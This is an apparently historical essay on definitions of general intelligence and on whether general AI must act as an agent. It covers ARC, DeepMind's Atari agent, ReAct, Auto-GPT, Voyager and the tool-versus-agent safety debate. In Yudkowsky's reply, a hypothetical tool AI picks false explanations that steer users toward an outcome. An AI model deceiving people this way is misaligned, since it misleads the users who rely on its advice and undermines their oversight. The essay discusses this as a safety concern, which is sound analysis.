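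The C-Test, designed by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, consists of questions graded by complexity, in which the test-taker gives the next item in a sequence such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Legg and Hutter thought this too passive. They wrote that success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator", because an agent has to find things out by acting and deal with the results. A system that could only answer questions would do badly in any environment it had to explore. This argument depends on whether general intelligence includes exploring and following through. People can do both, but someone who defines general intelligence by reasoning and knowledge can leave them out without contradiction.

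### Adapting with too little time, and learning from few examples

Wang had defined intelligence in 1995 as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". For example, a pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of a car cannot consider every possibility before the car arrives. On this view, AIXI is a poor model of intelligence because it has unlimited time to compute. Bratman and colleagues had also started from the shortage of time, but they used it to explain why agents need plans rather than to define intelligence.

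Legg and Hutter objected that we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to dividing ability by brain size, but Wang's point was that shortages make intelligence necessary. Legg and Hutter came close to agreeing when they wrote that a system with enough time might solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of solutions, which would not take much intelligence.

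François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, was more concerned with how much practice a system needs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because the player had to learn chess with abilities that also work elsewhere. We can't infer the same from a chess program's skill, because its programmers used their own intelligence to write it and the program may have none.

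Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how different the new situations were from the old ones. If two programs with similar prior knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Its advantage would shrink or disappear if its developers had built in the strategy of a similar game. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours quick learners, because slow ones miss rewards early on, but it does not discount knowledge that the designers supplied.

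Chollet also wanted the tasks to be new to both the system and its developers. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved the geometric analogies found in intelligence tests. Evans knew what kind of question the program would face, and had in effect solved the problem himself while writing it. Using many tasks does not prevent this if the developers know them in advance.

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. A puzzle might show three pairs of grids, where the second grid in each pair is the same as the first except that every enclosed area is filled in yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles can be solved without language or schooling, using only the kinds of knowledge that psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects persist, that agents have goals,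 that small numbers can be compared and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

Programs did badly on ARC for several years. After they improved, Chollet and colleagues released a harder version. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 percent on it. The contest limited how much computing an entry could use. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 percent, at a much higher cost per puzzle. Cost matters because the definition is about efficiency, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

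Aguilera Briones warns that the test may measure only skill at one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything in our loose everyday idea of intelligence. Someone who learns card games slowly but gives wise advice about a divorce is a problem for the definition.

Under Chollet's definition, a general AI could be an agent or a passive system, provided that it learns new things quickly. The definition covers tasks that need only a single answer as well as games that last for hours. The original ARC puzzles involve no exploring, unlike the small games in the later version, ARC-AGI-3.

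### Definitions based on work

Nils Nilsson, by then retired from Stanford, proposed in 2005 to replace abstract definitions with an employment test. An AI passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson wanted a system that people could teach to do any of these jobs, much as they train a new employee, rather than a separate program for each of thousands of jobs.

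Such a system would have to learn, so Nilsson's test is closer to Chollet's definition than it first appears. Some jobs in the test also require the system to act. A program could translate contracts by returning text, but one that managed a hotel would have to order supplies, notice that they had not arrived and telephone somebody.

OpenAI, founded in 2015 to build AGI, defined it in its Charter of April 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that excelled at every intellectual task but waited for a person to approve each step would not qualify. Because the definition requires autonomy, only agents can count as AGI. Citing it as evidence that agents lead to AGI would therefore be circular, but it is good evidence of what one of the most influential companies was trying to build. The definition also leaves out unpaid work such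 as raising children, and the plural "systems" leaves open whether one system must do most of the work or many could share it.

### An agent that learned to play Atari

Legg pursued the idea of an agent that learns in many environments at DeepMind, which he founded in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company's stated aim was to build general intelligence. Its first famous agent learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. DeepMind described the agent in 2013, when it played seven games, and in *Nature* in 2015, when it played 49.

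Earlier game programs had relied on people to say what mattered in each game. DeepMind's agent received only the picture on the screen, the score and the list of possible joystick actions. It combined reinforcement learning with a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections change in training. It worked like this:

1. The network receives the last four frames as small grey images, which show where things are and which way they are moving.
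2. For each possible action, it estimates how many points will follow in the long run, counting later points slightly less than earlier ones.
3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it acts at random, in case it discovers something better.
4. It stores what it saw, what it did, what it scored and what it saw next, in a memory that holds the latest million steps.
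5. It keeps drawing random samples from this memory and adjusts the network to make its estimates fit them better.

Suppose the agent is playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and it estimates that moving left will lead to 5 points. It moves left and breaks a brick for 1 point. From the new screen, its best estimate of the points still to come is 4.6. If each step of delay reduces the value of a point by 1 percent, moving left now looks worth 1 + 0.99 × 4.6, or about 5.55 points. Training therefore raises the old estimate of 5 slightly. Over millions of such corrections, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the points those moves make possible late in the game.

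DeepMind put the scores on a scale where random play is 0 percent and a professional games tester's score is 100 percent. The agent reached at least 75 percent, which DeepMind counted as human level, in 29 of the 49 games. In Breakout it scored about 1,300 percent, after learning to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball behind it. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 percent. The player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap and avoid a skull before earning any points, and an agent pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it had no reward to learn from.

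The same design and settings worked for every game, which was a step towards generality. Programmers had to describe the actions for STRIPS and the softbot, but not for this agent. But DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, so the network that mastered Breakout could not play Pong. The agent had about 38 days' worth of play on each game, while the human tester had about two hours of practice. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard set, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, about 42 years of continuous play. By Chollet's definition, its scores mostly reflected the amount of experience it had rather than its intelligence.

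### Universe

To widen the range of environments, OpenAI released Universe in December 2016. The software let an agent use more than a thousand games, websites and other programs as a person would, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that one agent would practise on many of these programs and apply what it learned to others it had never seen. Universe was an attempt to put the argument from experience into practice, in the kind of software environment that Etzioni had recommended in 1993.

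It disappointed, partly because the programs ran in real time, so agents could not practise at many times normal speed as they could in an Atari simulator. Delays between an action and the resulting picture made it hard to tell which action had caused what. For many games, the software had to read the score off the screen. Even without these faults, rewards would have been rare, because most useful tasks on a computer, like the game Montezuma's Revenge, give a reward only after a series of correct actions. If a web form took five correct clicks in a row, with 20 things to click on each time, an agent clicking at random would succeed on average once in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, its first reward would take about a year.

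OpenAI withdrew Universe within a couple of years and directed users to a simpler collection of old console games. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on such agents at OpenAI, said in 2025 that the project had come far too early, because the networks did not yet have the general knowledge needed to make sensible first attempts. A person filling in an unfamiliar form, by contrast, already knows what "Submit" means. Universe's failure is evidence against learning everything by acting, but a system that already knows a good deal may still benefit from practice.

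### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. David Silver had led the work on AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero's only reward in Go came at the end of a game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all three together because winning required all three.

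Silver and colleagues extended this reasoning to the natural world. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. They argued that the choice of reward might hardly matter in a rich enough world. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent machines and eventually set up a pebble-collecting company. Silver and colleagues thought that one goal in one sufficiently complicated environment could produce general intelligence, which Legg and Hutter had measured across many environments with many goals.

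"Reward is Enough" (2021) argued that recorded data would not be an adequate substitute for learning by acting. For example, even a huge set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. An agent that acts can find and correct gaps in its own knowledge, and can try things that nobody in the data did.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its supporters kept asserting it without specific evidence. Almost any behaviour maximises some reward if one chooses the reward afterwards. Silver and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by saying that abilities would arise from simple rewards not designed to produce them. But apart from games and some work with robot arms, their examples were imagined, and they acknowledged that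 the real examples were far narrower than anything an animal faces.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) objected to combining every goal into one number. A kitchen robot, for example, should keep the room clean and avoid hurting the child who plays there. If both goals go into a single total, enough cleanliness can make up for some danger to the child. Vamplew and colleagues preferred agents that keep such goals separate. Silver and colleagues had said that a single number can represent trade-offs between goals. That is true of many trade-offs, but someone has to set the right weight for each goal in advance.

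A bigger gap separates what the best possible agent would do from what a learning agent will find. The best possible pebble collector might well found a company. An agent learning by trial and error may find one good beach and stay there, because everything it tries nearby earns fewer pebbles. Silver and colleagues conjectured that powerful agents in complex environments would become intelligent in practice, but they gave no guarantee about how much experience the agents would need. Something like this happened in evolution, but it took billions of years and an entire planet. Even if reward is enough in that sense, it may be a hopeless way to train an agent from scratch.

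### The era of experience

By 2025 language models had become far more general than any agent trained by reward alone. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, revised the argument to account for this. They accepted that models trained on human text had reached "a sweeping level of generality", and that earlier agents trained by reward had not progressed from simulations, with closed problems and exact rewards, to open-ended problems in the real world.

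Silver and Sutton now based their case for learning from experience on the limits of human data. They thought that developers had used, or soon would use, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. More importantly, text contains only what people already know. A model trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago would explain the planets as Newton did, and more training on the same text would not lead it to quantum mechanics. People replaced old theories by making predictions and checking them against the world, and Silver and Sutton argued that an AI would have to do the same. An agent's own experience also becomes more useful as the agent improves, because a better agent reaches situations that a worse one never does.

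The best example in the 2025 paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience" was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by attempting proofs, which a proof checker accepted or rejected.

They wanted future agents to learn continuously over months or years, whereas a chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh. A health assistant might follow a user's sleep and exercise, predict how a suggestion would change them, and correct its predictions when they were wrong. Its reward would come from the results of its advice, not from an expert's opinion of it. In their example, someone who has eaten a cake gives a better signal about it than someone who has only read the recipe. The user would set a goal, such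 as getting fitter, and the system would choose measurements of progress towards it, then adjust them if the user was unhappy.

AlphaProof is a favourable case, because a proof checker is fast, cheap to run and never wrong. A health assistant has to wait weeks to see whether its advice worked, and a user's heart rate may fall for unrelated reasons. Silver and Sutton acknowledged that real trials take time, and suggested that this might usefully slow AI's self-improvement. The delay also makes their argument much weaker for medicine or management than for mathematics and programming.

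Sutton put the contrast more sharply in a talk in Singapore in June 2025, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He showed a video of an infant exploring its toys and said that language models could not gain new knowledge through experience in this way. His description fit models trained only on text, but companies were already training language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, as Silver and Sutton had pointed out. Silver later left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue learning from experience. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that the company's first funding round was expected to raise about a billion dollars.

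### Whether practice carries over

According to the argument from experience, practice should help an agent with tasks it has not practised. Early tests gave this little support. Chollet complained that researchers had long tested agents trained by reward on the same games they trained on. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious trained an agent to play Breakout and then moved the paddle slightly higher up the screen. The agent's score collapsed, though a human player would barely notice the change. OpenAI found in 2018 that agents trained on thousands of levels of a simple platform game still did better on those levels than on new ones. Chollet added that even success on new levels would show little, because they are still part of the same task.

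Training agents on a wider range of tasks helped them handle new ones. DeepMind reported in 2023 that an agent called AdA, trained on an enormous variety of small games in a simulated three-dimensional world, could work out unfamiliar games there in a few attempts, about as quickly as people. But the games shared the same objects and physics, so the result is little evidence of how well such an agent would handle other kinds of tasks, such as working in a kitchen or with spreadsheets.

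Results with language models were more encouraging. In early 2025 Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained a model to follow a route through a city using instructions such as "turn north", then tested it with "turn left" and "turn right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy at each step of the new version from 81 to 92 percent, while training the same model to copy correct examples cut it to about 1 percent. Apparently the model had learned something about finding its way through reinforcement learning, but had only memorised the form of the answers when it copied examples. However, reinforcement learning worked only after some initial training by copying.

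Later that year Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models trained for mathematical reasoning. Those trained by reinforcement learning tended to improve on other subjects too, while those trained by copying often got worse at them. The improvement supports the argument from experience, since the models got better at tasks they had not practised. But they were practising answers to mathematics problems, not exploring a city or running a business, so the result supports learning by trial and error more than building agents.

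Researchers at Tsinghua University questioned how much such training adds. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but when each model had hundreds, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. This suggests that the training had mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. A team at the chip company Nvidia then trained a model for much longer, on more varied problems, and reported that it solved some that the original model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had.

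Language models acquired most of their breadth from text, as Silver and Sutton accept, so the claim that general ability can only come from acting is hard to defend. There is better support for the more modest claim that a system that has already learned a great deal from people can improve further by practising, and that some of the improvement carries over to tasks it did not practise. The evidence up to 2025 came mainly from problems whose answers a computer could check.

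## Language models turned into agents, 2020 to 2024

Language models took no actions, but they had the breadth that agents trained by reward had lacked. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on hundreds of billions of words of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a document, it picked a likely next word or piece of a word, added it to the text and predicted again. With a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, answer questions and write short programs, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for each task.

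GPT-3 was still not an agent. Given the words "To find out whether the shop is open, I will", it might continue with "phone them", but it could not make the call, so it got no answer, and it kept no memory of the exchange once the text ended. It also had no goal, and would just as readily have continued a story about a caller who gives up.

### A loop around the model

A short program can turn such a model into an agent without changing the model:

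1. The program writes a prompt that contains the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model continues the text. Its output includes a command in an agreed format, such as "search" followed by a phrase.
3. The program spots the command, stops the model and runs the tool.
4. It adds the result to the record, which serves as the agent's memory. If the record grows too long for the model to read at once, the program has to shorten it or store parts of it elsewhere.
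5. It sends the longer text back to the model, which produces the next step. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished, or when the program reaches a limit on steps.

The model still only predicts text. But when that text records someone competently pursuing a goal, a likely next entry is a sensible action, and the program now carries it out.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model write "thoughts" as well as commands. A thought is a sentence that has no effect outside the record. It might divide the goal into parts, note what the last result showed or say what to try next. This expanded the agent's choices from the set of commands, A, to the union of A and L, where L is everything that can be written in language.

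One of their examples asks how high the land is in the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into. The only tools are a search that returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, a command that finds a phrase on the page, and a command that gives the final answer. People wrote this run for the model to imitate:

| Thought | Command | Result |
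|---|---|---|
| Find the orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then that area's elevation | Search for the Colorado orogeny | A description that doesn't mention the eastern sector |
| Look for the eastern sector on this page | Find "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| Now find the elevation of the High Plains | Search for the High Plains | The name can mean either of two regions |
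| The American region is the right one | Search for the High Plains in the United States | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| That answers the question | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

Nobody could have written the fourth command in advance, because it became necessary only when the third search failed. The model reads the record both to plan and to detect when a plan has gone wrong, whereas Shakey needed a separate program for each task.

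Yao and colleagues tried the method on PaLM, a large Google language model, without retraining it. One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. When PaLM wrote thoughts as well as commands, it succeeded in 71 percent of games with the best of six sets of examples, and in 57 percent on average. With commands alone, its best result was 45 percent. An older agent, trained to imitate 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task, succeeded in 37 percent. PaLM was shown two demonstrations, but it had already learned from its training text that desk lamps are usually found on desks. On a simulated shopping site, it bought a fully suitable product 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for expert human shoppers.

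Acting helped less with answering questions. On one set of factual questions, PaLM did slightly worse with Wikipedia (27 percent) than when it reasoned from memory (29 percent). Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found invented facts in more than half of the wrong answers from memory, but in none of the agent's. However, the agent often repeated a thought and a command that had already failed, or never recovered from a search that returned nothing useful.

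### Auto-GPT

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Two weeks later the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, free software that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed in a role and a few goals, and GPT-4 divided these into smaller tasks and chose commands to search the web, read and write files or run code. Auto-GPT also saved notes in a database and retrieved those that resembled the current situation. In one mode it ran without asking anyone to approve its steps.

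ReAct's agents had worked in a few prepared environments for a few dozen steps at most, but Auto-GPT accepted almost any goal and could run indefinitely. Within a month, more than 100,000 people had marked it as a favourite on the software site GitHub, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. A similar program was called BabyAGI, a name that presupposed a link between agents and general intelligence. Fortune (2023) suggested that people could use BabyAGI to run a content marketing business.

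In practice, these programs were poor at finishing tasks. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried both and found no practical use that either handled well. Auto-GPT would typically divide a task into ever smaller ones, lose track of what it had done and repeat it, while the user paid for every call to the model. Errors also had more steps to accumulate over in a long task.

Researchers who tested Auto-GPT reported similar trouble, though some of them were promoting rival systems. *AutoGen* (2023), which describes one such rival, reports that Auto-GPT struggled with tasks that had complex rules. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, ran agents of this type on the simulated house and shopping site. The agents did significantly better when they received suggestions from a smaller model trained on those tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that a general model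 needs only a loop and some tools.

### Voyager

Auto-GPT kept notes but did not get better at anything. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that got better at playing the game Minecraft. Players explore a large world, gather materials and make tools. They need better tools to collect better materials, so they work up from wood through stone and iron to diamond.

Voyager used GPT-4 to propose each task, based on what the agent was carrying, where it was and what it had already done. GPT-4 then wrote a small program to do the task. If the program failed, Voyager sent the game's messages back to GPT-4, which revised the program. For example, when an attempt to make a stone shovel produced a message that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks, GPT-4 added a step to get them. A separate copy of GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. If it was, the software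 saved the program in a library so that later programs could use it. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

In 1972, STRIPS also saved its plans for reuse, but it produced them by reasoning about a model of the world. Voyager saved only programs that had passed a check in the game. This was a form of learning from experience that changed only the library of saved programs, not GPT-4 itself.

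Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It made a diamond tool in one run out of three, and no other agent made one at all. Wang and colleagues then put the agents in a new Minecraft world with nothing to start from and gave them four new tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each:

| Agent | Successes in 12 attempts |
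|---|---|
| Voyager | 12 |
| Voyager without its library | 11 |
| Auto-GPT with Voyager's library | 4 |
| Auto-GPT | 0 |

Wang and colleagues had to adapt Auto-GPT to the game themselves, so its result of zero may be partly due to their adaptation. As the second row shows, the library made Voyager faster, but Voyager could do nearly all of the new tasks without it. Most of Voyager's advantage apparently came from something other than the library. When Wang and colleagues removed the checking step in a separate experiment, Voyager found 73 percent fewer items.

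Voyager's world was also easier than it looks. The agent received its position and nearby objects as text rather than images, and moved using ready-made commands, so it avoided the problems of vision and movement that had occupied Shakey's builders. People have written a great deal about Minecraft, and GPT-4 had presumably been trained on much of it. Even so, it sometimes gave the agent the task of making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The checker also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

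### Early scores

In 2023 and 2024 researchers built tests to compare such agents with people:

| Test | What it asks for | Best agent at release | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (2023) | Tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop and a forum | 14% | 78% |
| GAIA (2023) | Factual questions that take several steps and tools to answer | 15% | 92% |
| OSWorld (2024) | Tasks in ordinary programs on a computer | 12% | 72% |

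The WebArena and OSWorld figures appear in Zhu and Cai's *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). One of GAIA's easier questions is how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. The best system on GAIA was GPT-4 with add-on tools that a person picked for each question. Auto-GPT, which chose its own tools, answered about 14 percent of the easiest questions and almost none of the others. In OSWorld, agents often clicked in the wrong place or lacked information about how a program worked.

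Zhu and Cai add that an agent that sometimes completes a task can be much less dependable than its score suggests. On a 2024 test of customer service, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 60 percent of retail cases on a single try, but fewer than 25 percent on all eight tries. Later agents have far exceeded all of these scores, but the scores are still useful for judging what people claimed about agents at the time.

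### The argument from missing parts

Many people treated the failures of 2023 as a list of abilities to add. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had started such a list that March in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought GPT-4's range, from law to music to mathematics, made it reasonable to call the model an early, incomplete AGI. But their definition of intelligence included planning, at which GPT-4 was weak. In one test, they asked it to change one number on the left side of 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 so that the total became 99. The solution is to change the 4 to a 7, which adds three nines, or 27. GPT-4 began its answer without working this out and got it wrong. They attributed the error to the way the model produces one word after another, with no chance to look ahead or go back. They also noted that it had no long-term memory, and they suggested giving such models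 agency as a direction for later research.

Three surveys then made the case for agents, by Lei Wang and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Zhiheng Xi and colleagues at Fudan University, both in 2023, and by Zane Durante and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft in 2024. Put together, their reasoning goes like this:

1. Earlier agents learned or followed rules for one kind of environment, and knew almost nothing outside it.
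2. Language models know something about nearly everything, and can reason in words about situations that nobody prepared them for.
3. They lack lasting memory, the ability to plan over many steps and the means to act.
4. Software can supply these, so a language model with the right parts around it is a general agent, and a large step towards AGI.

The Renmin survey divided the added software into four modules. According to *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one gives the agent a role, another stores and retrieves past events, a third breaks tasks into steps, and the fourth carries out the steps with tools.

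The surveys argue for the first three points and for the claim that language models make good agents. Xi and colleagues, for example, take the four properties in Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition of an agent and give reasons to think that a language model could have each of them. But the surveys mostly assume that agents lead to AGI. The Renmin survey opens by stating that researchers have long seen agents as a promising route there. Xi and colleagues open similarly, although near the end they list the question as unsettled and give both sides. Durante and colleagues come closest to giving a separate reason, arguing that a model which acts in a real or simulated environment will make up fewer things because the environment corrects it. The ReAct results support this for facts that an agent can look up, but making fewer things up is not enough for general intelligence.

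Durante and colleagues also wrote that the 1956 Dartmouth conference had defined AI systems as artificial life forms that gather information from their environment and interact with it usefully. The Dartmouth proposal contains no such definition, and only Minsky's section comes close to one.

Haque, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) make the same argument more strongly in *Emergence of Agentic AI*. They say that generative AI has no memory, cannot use tools and cannot break a complex goal into steps, and that only agentic AI can achieve the aims that have driven the field. But they include acting autonomously among those aims, so a system that doesn't act autonomously fails by definition. They also chose their articles by searching for terms such as "agentic AI" and "intelligent agent", which makes sense for a review of agents but is a poor way to find out whether other systems could achieve the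 same aims. The claim that generative AI cannot break a goal into steps was already out of date in 2023, when GPT-4 was doing so inside Auto-GPT and Voyager.

OpenAI built the link into its own planning. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a scale of five levels for measuring progress towards AGI:

1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
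3. Agents, which can spend several days acting for a user.
4. Innovators, which help to invent things.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at the first level and close to the second. The scale shows that the company expected to build agents on the way to something more general, but it includes no reason why invention should come after them. A system that reasoned well enough might help with an invention just by answering a scientist's questions.

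### Which parts were missing

Experiments can test only the fourth point in the surveys' reasoning, and the early results were mixed. The software around a model clearly matters. On SWE-bench, a test that asks for repairs to real programs, GPT-4 Turbo fixed about 1 percent of the faults when researchers showed it some relevant files and asked for a solution. It fixed 12.5 percent in a harness called SWE-agent, which let it open files, edit them and run tests.

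Auto-GPT had memory, tools and a way of dividing up tasks, but it still failed. Its parts did not do what their names suggested. Its memory, for example, was a database that returned similar notes, which is a weak substitute for remembering what one was doing and why. The model also had to use the parts well. Wang and colleagues tested Voyager with the older GPT-3.5 writing its programs instead of GPT-4, and changed nothing else. The GPT-4 version found 5.7 times as many items.

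In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It could try an approach, detect that it had failed and start again, and it did far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming problems without any agent software. Bubeck and colleagues had been right that something like planning was missing. OpenAI added it through further training, which is closer to the argument from experience than to the idea of adding modules to a finished model.

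Zhu and Cai warn against treating these developments as a single progression towards autonomy. People call a system "more agentic" when it has a stronger model, better software around it, a longer task or access to something more consequential, but none of these implies the others. For example, giving an agent access to a bank account lets it do more without making it better at planning.

### Had the new researchers reinvented agents?

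The new work somewhat irritated researchers who had worked on agents for decades. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that these terms are mostly new names for agents and multi-agent systems, and that people who use them overlook what the older field had worked out. From 1996, for example, an industry body called FIPA issued standards for messages between agents, so that a program could tell whether a message was a question, a statement of fact or an offer. Researchers also studied how agents can negotiate and decide which other agents to trust. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) makes a similar case for belief-desire-intention designs, because people can inspect their structure and verify what they will do.

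The complaint is fair where agents have to deal with each other. In 2024 and 2025, companies published new standards for connecting agents to tools and to other agents. Zhu and Cai find that these standards make it easier to link systems but don't establish whether it is safe to delegate anything to those systems. The older work on trust addressed this sort of problem.

Foster accepts that neither agents nor planning programs are new, and points to Remote Agent, which planned a spacecraft's activities in 1999. In Foster's view, the difference is that engineers had to write a model of the task before an older planner, such as STRIPS, could start. An agent based on a language model has to work out much of this while it acts, including which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether it can undo an action.

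This is a good answer, and the history of the older systems supports it. Etzioni's group had to describe more than forty UNIX commands to their softbot by hand, whereas GPT-4 had been trained on the manuals. Language models also largely answer Bar-Hillel's objection that no program could always pick out the facts that matter. A model planning a trip to the airport will bring up traffic, taxis and the departure time without anybody having listed them, because it learned to do so from text.

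If the hand-written descriptions were correct, however, a classical planner's plan was guaranteed to work. Foster acknowledges that a language model's plan has no such guarantee. The softbot could use only commands that somebody had described to it, while GPT-4 sometimes wrote programs for Voyager that called nonexistent functions.

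## The dispute over whether general AI has to be an agent, 2012 to 2026

The people who turned language models into agents mostly assumed that a general AI should act. Others had been arguing about that since 2012. They disagreed about whether an AI could be general without being an agent and whether it would be safer that way, and they sometimes answered one question with an argument about the other.

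### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected AGI to be an extremely powerful agent, so it worked on how to give such an agent a goal that would not harm people. Karnofsky (2012) objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that AGI didn't have to be an agent.

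Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he could. It scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. A tool and an agent can both start by working out from their data which action would best produce some result. The tool then reports that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that people should expect AGI to work the same way.

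Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. Some people thought an AI would have to rewrite its own code to become general, and that this would make it an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others pointed out that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. He replied that the tool could report which data it needed and why, and that people could let it collect some kinds itself once its proposals had proved safe. He did not really dispute that people might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, but he said this called for security measures rather than research into harmless goals.

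### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that a general tool would be much less safe than it sounded, because its internal workings would be a lot like an agent's. It would need a model of the world, a way to search through plans, and a model of the user so that it could explain the plan it found. He did not claim that such a tool was impossible.

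Explaining a plan is harder than displaying a route. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations, too many for a person to check. A tool therefore has to select what to tell the user, and its programmers have to decide what makes one explanation better than another. If they score explanations by the results, the program may select a false statement that gets the user to do the right thing, but if they score accuracy alone, it may select a true statement that does the user terrible harm.

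Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's description of software. Computers move data around in memory without a person's approval, and a car's stability control brakes a single wheel without consulting the driver. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers often don't make software wait for a person's decision because it isn't worth the delay.

He was right that "just give advice" is not a specification, but this is an argument about safety. It supports Karnofsky on whether general AI has to be an agent. If a general tool and a general agent would contain much the same machinery, anyone who could build the agent could probably build the tool.

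*Tools want to become agents*, a short post from the same debate, adds that good advice from a tool may be to use an agent. Suppose a hospital asks a tool how best to shorten its waiting lists with the resources it has. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it manage the appointments. The hospital can refuse, but it would then knowingly choose a worse plan.

### Why Gwern expected agents to win

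The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that people would abandon tool AIs for two reasons, one of them economic. People would rather be driven to their destination than given directions, and a person who has to carry out or approve every step limits how much a better AI can help. If the traveller planning her trip to Lisbon spends ten minutes waiting for the chatbot and fifty checking fares and booking, a chatbot that answered instantly would save her only ten minutes of the hour.

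People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players may consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

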